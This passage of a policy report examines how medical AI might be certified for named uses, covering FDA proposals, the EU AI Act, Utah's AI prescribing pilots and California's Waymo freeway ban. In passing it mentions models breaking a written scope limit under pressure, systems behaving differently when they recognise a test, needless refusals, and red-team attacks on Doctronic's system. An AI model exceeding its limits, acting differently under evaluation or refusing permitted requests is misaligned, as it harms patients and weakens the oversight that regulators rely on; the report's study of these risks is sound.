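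Several elements match failures that researchers have found in experiments. A test of information gathering should catch a model that doesn't ask a vomiting patient about diabetes. A test of scope would include attempts to persuade the system to exceed its limits, through emotional pressure or a long conversation that gradually changes subject. The FDA would also count needless refusals as failures, which matters when someone asks a product approved for something else for help in an emergency. None of the ten elements covers whether a system behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

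A public benchmark may be a poor test because the model saw the questions during training, nearly every model already scores close to the maximum, or the cases do not resemble real patients. The FDA is considering letting independent organisations maintain the test sets and run part of the assessment. It would want any judge, including another language model, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics, which is paid to build AI judges, favours them because they would let a company have experts mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000. However, even an independent AI judge may share the tested model's blind spots.

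The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check whether good benchmark results carry over to practice. The FDA lists five methods, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

- running the system on stored inputs from real patients
- shadow deployment, in which the system runs on a live ward but nobody treating the patients sees its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
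- review by clinicians of how the system handled real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Not every device would need a prospective study, but the alternatives have limits. Stored inputs can't show what a patient would have answered if the system had asked a different question. Shadow deployment uses live cases, but it can't show whether a nurse would follow bad advice or ignore good advice. An actor can hold back a symptom until the system asks about it, but isn't frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues found that people did far worse with a model than the model did alone, and they needed untrained users working on the problem themselves to find this. A manufacturer would have trouble justifying weaker evidence for a product that patients will use at home.

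The manufacturer would also need a standard to compare the system with. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. The median is the easier target, and a system could reach it on average while making one serious mistake that few doctors make. The system could repeat that mistake at every hospital that uses it, harming more patients than one poor doctor would.

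Lenz doubts that the proposal is new, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers call verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs). Lenz's more serious criticism is that the FDA doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should write the specification for a product whose outputs vary and may keep changing. Without a specification, the manufacturer has no firm basis for deciding what counts as a pass.

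### Whether a licence abandons approval by use

The FDA borrowed the idea of competence from the way doctors qualify. Examiners test a doctor on a selection of cases, senior doctors supervise the first years of practice, and everyone infers that the doctor will cope with other cases. Eglovitch reports that the FDA cites two studies that describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device review. The studies propose examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation instead.

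An authority could apply this idea by declaring a system a competent clinician and allowing it to perform any medical task, which would abandon approval by use. Or it could use broad tests to support approval for a wide but stated use, such as advising adults with diabetes between appointments. The FDA's paper describes the second approach, since the intended use would determine which tests apply and how demanding they are.

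An American medical licence covers all of medicine, but each hospital decides which procedures a doctor may perform there. An AI regulator could similarly accept one set of general test results for many products and still require each hospital or manufacturer to show that the system works for a particular task.

Success on tested cases is weaker evidence of success on untested ones for an AI system than for a person. A doctor who can explain how to treat diabetic ketoacidosis will almost certainly think to ask a vomiting patient about diabetes, because the two skills develop together in training. The models that Hua and colleagues tested did not ask about diabetes in their first replies, although such models do very well on written medical cases. Competence in one task therefore supports a narrower approval for an AI system than for a person.

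In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It wants manufacturers to prove performance on particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, under defined conditions of use. These tasks are close to the FDA's ten elements. The Chamber and the agency disagree less about the tests than about what passing them would imply. On that question, the Chamber, which represents device makers and AI developers, is arguing for something close to context-bound certification.

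How much an approval restricts a product depends on how broadly the regulator lets the manufacturer describe its use. "Primary care advice" could include pregnancy, children's fevers, psychosis and the side effects of cancer drugs. Like a "tool type" indication, it would exclude very little. If the approval covered only insulin advice for adults with type 2 diabetes, the company would need new evidence before it could offer the product to children.

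### Master files for foundation models

The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" because many device makers will build on another company's model. It would work like the confidential files that material suppliers already submit. The developer would describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients and its safeguards. According to Applied Clinical Trials, filing one would not authorise the model for any device, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

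The file would also record whether the developer promises to tell customers about updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible defences against unannounced changes. A device maker could insist on a fixed version, or run the same test set every night and look for changes in the answers, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. A nightly test would catch a broad decline sooner than a rare new error, for the same statistical reasons that rare errors are hard to find before sale.

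Disclosure would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical devices are a small part of the market for general-purpose models, as implants were for DuPont's Teflon. Innolitics thinks a good file could attract device makers as customers. If that isn't enough, a legislature could offer some liability protection to developers who disclose, as Congress did for suppliers of implant materials, or the FDA could refuse devices built on models it knows too little about.

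### Less evidence before sale and more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA might also rely on a predetermined change control plan, in which it agrees in advance to let the manufacturer make certain changes to the product without a new application.

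Innolitics considers monitoring after sale the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and costs so much that it can bankrupt a company. Monitoring covers the product people actually use and can find failures that nobody predicted. This is a strong argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for reducing the evidence required before sale, because patients would use the product while its performance is still uncertain.

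Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 0.1% are dangerously wrong, and clinicians review a random 500. The chance that they see no dangerous answer in a given month is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. After six months and 3,000 reviewed answers, there is a 95% chance that they have seen at least one, but by then the system will have given about 600. In a shadow deployment, clinicians could have reviewed the same 3,000 answers without exposing any patients to them. The product would have reached patients six months later, which is also a real drawback if it helps most of them.

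The history of medical devices gives some reason for caution, because manufacturers of surgical mesh avoided most of the patient studies that the FDA ordered. Lenz reports that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. A regulator that did make the trade could issue clearances that lapse, as Lee and colleagues recommend, so that a company could not keep selling its product by doing nothing.

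### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice by mid-autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, names patients, health care providers and device firms among the commenters. Because people choose whether to comment, the number on each side is a poor measure of how widely a view is held, but the positions show who expects to bear the burden.

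Groups that represent health care providers want developers to be held responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for the model and the product's design, which a doctor can't inspect, but less so for local conditions, since the Michigan hospital's own staff found that Epic's sepsis model did poorly there. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has called for oversight that varies with risk and protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

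The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them only to decide how much evidence and monitoring a product needs, not to determine its legal class or route to market. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two companies might otherwise place the same product differently. It also warns that if a small change in wording moved a product into a much more demanding category, companies would design around the boundary rather than reduce the risk, as some already do to avoid FDA review altogether.

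The Chamber also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at the next appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. That distinction is sound, but it assumes the patient will wait for the appointment, and a manufacturer should have to show that most patients do.

Patient advocates and some academics worry more about products the FDA doesn't review at all. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers advertise them for health. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, welcomed the FDA's interest in monitoring. She thinks vendors should keep their products working well after sale but has found that this is "not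 always happening."

Device companies were divided on how urgently they need rules. The head of Aidoc, which makes radiology software, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. UpDoc's head praised the paper and feared a patchwork of rules if the FDA did not lead. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises such companies, said that nobody wants to be the "guinea pig", so many are keeping to administrative tools until the FDA explains what it wants.

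### What the FDA has authorised

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The agency had given a few such products "breakthrough" status, including software from Aidoc that drafts reports on chest X-rays. That status gives a company closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell. Other generative AI products can reach patients without authorisation, through the FDA's TEMPO pilot or because their makers consider them wellness products.

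UpDoc's maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients, which seems to contradict the spokesperson. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate clinical service, but never mentions a language model. It compares the app with an earlier insulin-dosing product and requires later versions to keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The agency apparently regards UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational front end, which helps to explain the difference between the two accounts.

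The FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study. The company submitted software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. That evidence was reasonable for the calculation, which engineers can check exhaustively, but the summary includes no results on how accurately the conversational part interprets what patients say. Dividing a product into functions can make approval by use workable for AI, but the reviewer then has to test the point where one function passes information to another.

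### Disclaimers and the UK workshop

Makers of consumer chatbots commonly warn users that their products are no substitute for a doctor. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such statements can help a company stay outside medical device law, but they have much less effect on what users do. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health.

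On 5 February 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed this problem at a workshop that was part of its AI Airlock programme, in which it examines new products with their makers. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the views of the participants, who included clinicians, companies, patient representatives and regulators. It does not represent the agency's policy.

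One of the two products was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. Its maker has declared it a class I device, so no outside body checks the evidence. It is hard to say when documentation becomes advice. Leaving an allergy out of a summary can affect treatment more than leaving out a hobby, although the software performs the same task in both cases. Connecting TORTUS more closely to patients' electronic records could also make its errors more serious. And if the notes are usually right, doctors may stop checking them, which would remove the safeguard that justifies the low class even if the certificate stayed accurate on paper.

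The other company, Numan, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness product. It wanted to add personalised explanations of blood test results. Participants thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or once the company claimed Nu could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They also noted that context can change the meaning of the same words. A recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

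Participants considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but not "You may have this disease." A rule based on this distinction would be easy to evade, because a developer could add "may" to every answer without changing what patients do next. It also fits poorly with existing UK rules. According to the MHRA's report, even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one if the product is aimed at the public. The FDA's approach of judging an instruction by its substance seems safer.

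The participants agreed that a simple disclaimer was not enough to keep a product outside device law or to keep users safe. They wanted technical limits, such as restricting answers to a fixed set of uses or disabling diagnostic answers in non-clinical tools. Weissman's experiment, in which models broke a written limit under pressure, supports their view. The participants also suggested a system for reporting products that people use outside their intended purpose, like the one researchers use to report security flaws in software.

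If a regulated health app refuses to answer a question, the patient can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer with no approval and no monitoring. Stronger limits could therefore improve the regulated product's safety record while leaving some patients worse off. The workshop produced no figures on how many users would switch or whether the answers they got elsewhere would be worse. Researchers could measure both in a trial that follows people after a refusal.

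The participants proposed that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice altogether. That would remove the unfair competition, but it would also block a lot of harmless and useful information, and a developer could not enforce it on models that people run on their own computers. A regulated product could reduce the problem by refusing less abruptly. It could explain why it won't answer, deal with anything urgent and connect the patient to a pharmacist or nurse.

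### Purpose and general-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI in all sectors, and many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown by the provider's instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documents. This definition comes close to describing a deployment context.

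The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under laws such as the one on medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. The list is short compared with all the things a chatbot can do, so the EU doesn't require prior approval for most uses.

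The Act gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties that apply whatever the models are used for. Developers must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. Combining these duties with rules for particular uses resembles the proposal to add rules on development to certification by use. The Act also requires developers to share some of the information that the FDA would leave to a voluntary master file, although the information goes to customers and, on request, to the authorities, rather than into a file that supports one product's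 approval.

Under Article 25, if a company changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, that company becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. A hospital that adapted an ordinary chatbot to triage emergency patients would be responsible for the assessment. The original provider would have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

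That exception gives a disclaimer legal force. A chatbot maker can exclude all high-risk purposes in its terms and so avoid the duty to help a hospital that ignores them, which is fair if the hospital had a choice of suppliers. But then the company that knows the model best may do the least to make a risky use safe. Article 25 also works poorly when nobody formally adapts anything. A nurse may start asking the hospital's letter-writing chatbot about triage without any decision by the hospital. A patient who asks the same question at home is not a "deployer" under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

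The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. For general-purpose chatbots, the Commission would need to settle whether excluding a use in the terms of use keeps a system out of the high-risk category when the maker knows that many people ignore the exclusion. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so a company could turn a chatbot into a triage tool and take on the duties for the high-risk system but not those for the model.

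The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The 2024 text set August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. Those two dates may not hold, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed leaving AI in medical devices mainly to device law.

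There is a good argument for relying on device law, because it makes developers start from users and hazards, as McDermid's downstream engineers do, rather than from what a model can do. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer has to state who will use the product and on which patients, identify what could go wrong in that use and in foreseeable misuse, and design the product to prevent it. For a dosing tool, the manufacturer would start with a tired nurse on a night ward and a misplaced decimal point that multiplies a dose by ten. A developer who began with the model's examination scores might never think of the safeguard this leads to, a check in the prescribing software that rejects impossible doses whichever model the tool uses.

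Certifying an AI system for a named use requires someone to decide what the system is for. A hospital buying a dosing tool can demand that the manufacturer do this, but the developer of a chatbot for the general public has no specific setting or user in mind. The developer could start with the requests users already make, using its logs to identify which medical questions are common and which the chatbot handles badly. The EU's medical device law would require this only if the developer gave the chatbot a medical purpose, and developers use disclaimers to deny such a purpose.

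## AI systems operating under permission for named conditions

Utah has the closest working equivalent of context-bound certification for medical AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that licenses the relevant profession can agree with a company not to enforce particular state rules against its product while the product performs one defined task. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement initially lasts up to 12 months, and the office can end it at any time. The state does not regard an agreement as an approval or endorsement of the product.

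### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The office's first clinical agreement, signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The AI may authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, provided the drug is on a list of 192. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) does not extend the relief to any of Doctronic's other services, which include a general health chatbot that has handled more than 14 million chats.

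A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software matches the name and drug, then checks a prescription network for anything more recent. The AI asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

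Ordinary software can check whether a drug is on the list. Checking whether the patient's condition is stable is harder, because the AI depends largely on what the patient reports, and people often leave out symptoms when they talk to a chatbot.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform without them.

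Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that the AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. If the same rates held once physicians stopped checking in advance, the AI would renew 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a physician would have objected to about 65 of those renewals. Not all of these would be errors, since physicians can also disagree with each other. In the earlier update, Doctronic had rated the risk from its reported disagreements as minor to moderate at most. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

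### What the medical bodies objected to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter objecting to the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that the state had not consulted it.

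The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. A commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), was more favourable and described the pilot's safeguards as meaningful.

Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and interactions could be more careful than current practice, even if it falls short of the assessment the board describes. The dispute is about patients' health, and the pilot's benchmarks don't settle it because they cover agreement with physicians, referrals, patient satisfaction and speed. The office plans to collect data on health outcomes later.

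The objections seem to have had some effect. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals, and independent clinicians review them before approval. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The state could correct the list without stopping renewals of the other 190 drugs.

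### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI made by Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor about their acne. The AI has to identify the condition and judge its severity, so more can go wrong than when renewing a prescription. The state therefore limited the AI to a short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

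The software must also block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drugs. Some of these limits depend on what patients disclose, so even well-built software can let through a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla cannot use the relief for any service outside its proposal. It also cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, so it lacks the defence that makers of consumer chatbots base on such disclaimers.

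Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases before the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). No results from the pilot itself have been published. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the same publication that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's product is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had given permission to market it. The same questions apply to Doctronic, although the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in that case, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

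### Loosening oversight in stages

Both Utah pilots start with a physician approving every prescription and reduce the checking as evidence accumulates. The table shows the stages in Doctronic's original agreement and those that ASCO AI in Oncology reports for Nolla.

| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before the AI issues it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
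| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | A second stage covering 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ, and some describe the second stage as ending at the 500th patient. According to the state's own summary, two physicians must approve each prescription at first. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops across hundreds of cases. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Doctronic's agreement lists how often the AI and physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no figure for it. The rate in its first five months was 91%, which would fall short of the 95% standard for acne.

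The state has already tightened one of Doctronic's thresholds. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug on the list. Physicians might have reviewed dozens of renewals for a common cholesterol drug and none for a blood thinner. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. The drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could advance. This partly addresses the problem of pooling contexts, though a group's overall results can still obscure the risk from one dangerous drug if the others are safe.

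Even 250 reviews without a dangerous renewal are weak evidence about serious errors. A group that passed them could still have a true rate of 1.2%, by the same calculation that gave 2,995 trials for a failure rate of 0.1%. The later reviews can reveal a problem, but they protect only later patients. A 5% sample would also miss, on average, 19 of every 20 dangerous renewals.

A company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. This is a sensible safeguard for events that someone notices, but a patient who slowly gets worse on an outdated drug may never trigger it.

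Utah is considering a law that would treat the later stages as operating without "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the office published on 24 November for the 2027 session. Meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it. Checking only samples, checking after the fact, or giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly would not count. AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

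The draft would also require hospitals to record each AI tool's version, the patients it serves, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, and who is told when the tool fails. For a dosing tool, this record would contain much of what a context-bound certificate needs. If the AI acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue the company that controls it as they would a health care provider. That company could be the developer, whereas Congress shielded most suppliers of implant materials from liability.

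### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA's TEMPO pilot makes a similar exchange at the federal level. The agency announced it in December 2025 for digital devices that help manage common chronic conditions, and planned to choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Two areas cover heart, kidney and metabolic disease at different stages, one covers muscle and joint pain, and one covers depression or anxiety. Clinicians use the devices within ACCESS, a Medicare experiment that pays for results such as lower blood pressure.

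For these uses, the FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and the rules for investigational devices. In return, manufacturers must collect and report data on how their devices perform in practice. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises the idea of accepting evidence gathered after sale in place of evidence required before it, and TEMPO puts that idea into effect.

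A manufacturer in TEMPO has not shown the FDA that its device is safe and effective, but the FDA has agreed to tolerate a named use while the manufacturer gathers evidence. That evidence should show whether patients' blood pressure or pain improves. It may miss rare errors, because average blood pressure can fall while a few patients receive dangerous advice. To find those errors, manufacturers would need to examine individual failures as well as averages.

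### Where California lets driverless cars drive

Driverless cars have operated under named conditions for longer and on a much larger scale. A car's operational design domain covers the types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and geographic area the car is designed to handle. Khlaaf would extend this idea to other AI systems. A manufacturer that applies to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a deployment permit must state its car's domain and design the car not to drive itself outside that domain.

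Companies must also test in stages under the rules that the California DMV approved in April 2026, as described in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). A company tests first with a safety driver and then without one, and must complete 50,000 miles at each stage before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars. A typical American drives that far in about four years. This is enough driving to reveal common faults but far too little to measure how often rare ones occur.

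Waymo, the largest operator, has a permit that covers a defined area. In November 2025 California's DMV enlarged that area from parts of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A car can reliably stay within such a boundary because it constantly tracks its position on a map.

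California's 2026 rules also let the authorities temporarily close an area to driverless cars during a public safety incident. Cars already inside must leave, and a company whose cars break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### The freeway bar of November 2026

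Waymo began opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after several of its cars drove on sections closed for construction. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the company worked on the fault and began resuming the rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo also recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*.

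On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in the Bay Area, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the agency acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

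The bar applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so the company can't test a repair on California freeways without a person in the car. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in the rest of the country, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

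City service continued because the ban and Waymo's own pause covered only freeways. A regulator can therefore withdraw permission for one context without shutting down the whole product. This makes it easier to act before anyone is hurt, because it disrupts the company and its passengers less than a complete ban would.

The DMV withdrew permission for freeway driving, even though most of it doesn't involve the closures and police traffic control that Waymo's cars had trouble with. A rule that allowed freeways but not closures would have relied on the cars to recognise closures, which they had failed to do. The DMV had to set the limit at a condition the cars could reliably detect, and freeways are marked on a map, whereas closures change as construction crews move their cones from night to night.

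A single named use can also include very different conditions. Permission to drive on freeways covers both an empty road at noon and a lane that a crew closed an hour ago, much as one ISO contact class covers both an implant that stays still and one that grinds against bone. A certificate for "drafting hospital letters" would cover both a routine appointment reminder and a letter telling a patient to stop a blood thinner before surgery. The certifier would have to look for unusual conditions within the approved use and test them separately.

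Waymo's overall safety figures could not have revealed the freeway problem. Its published analyses have found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. This is useful evidence about the service as a whole, although Waymo chose the comparison. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only about six months before the May pause, so they probably account for a small share of the miles. The count of injury crashes also leaves out cases where a car enters a closure without injuring anyone, however close it comes to a road worker.

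### Short lists, closed gates and rare harms

These schemes all use something more dependable than an instruction to restrict what the AI can do. A pharmacy system can reject a drug that is not on Doctronic's list, Nolla's AI selects from treatments that doctors approved in advance, and Waymo can remove freeways from its cars' routes. An open-ended assistant has no comparable restriction on its advice, which only a filter or the model's own training can limit.

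The tasks in Utah's pilots are also unusually suitable for testing. The state's office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer could do greater and less reversible harm, and it has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots. Success with acne creams would therefore be weak evidence that the same stages would work for chemotherapy or psychiatric crises.

None of the schemes has run long enough to measure rare harm. If 500 Nolla patients used the service without a serious injury, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. The state would need about 30,000 patients without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Driverless cars would need a very long record before anyone could estimate their death rate well. There is slightly more than one death for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so at that rate only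 two or three deaths would be expected in 200 million miles.
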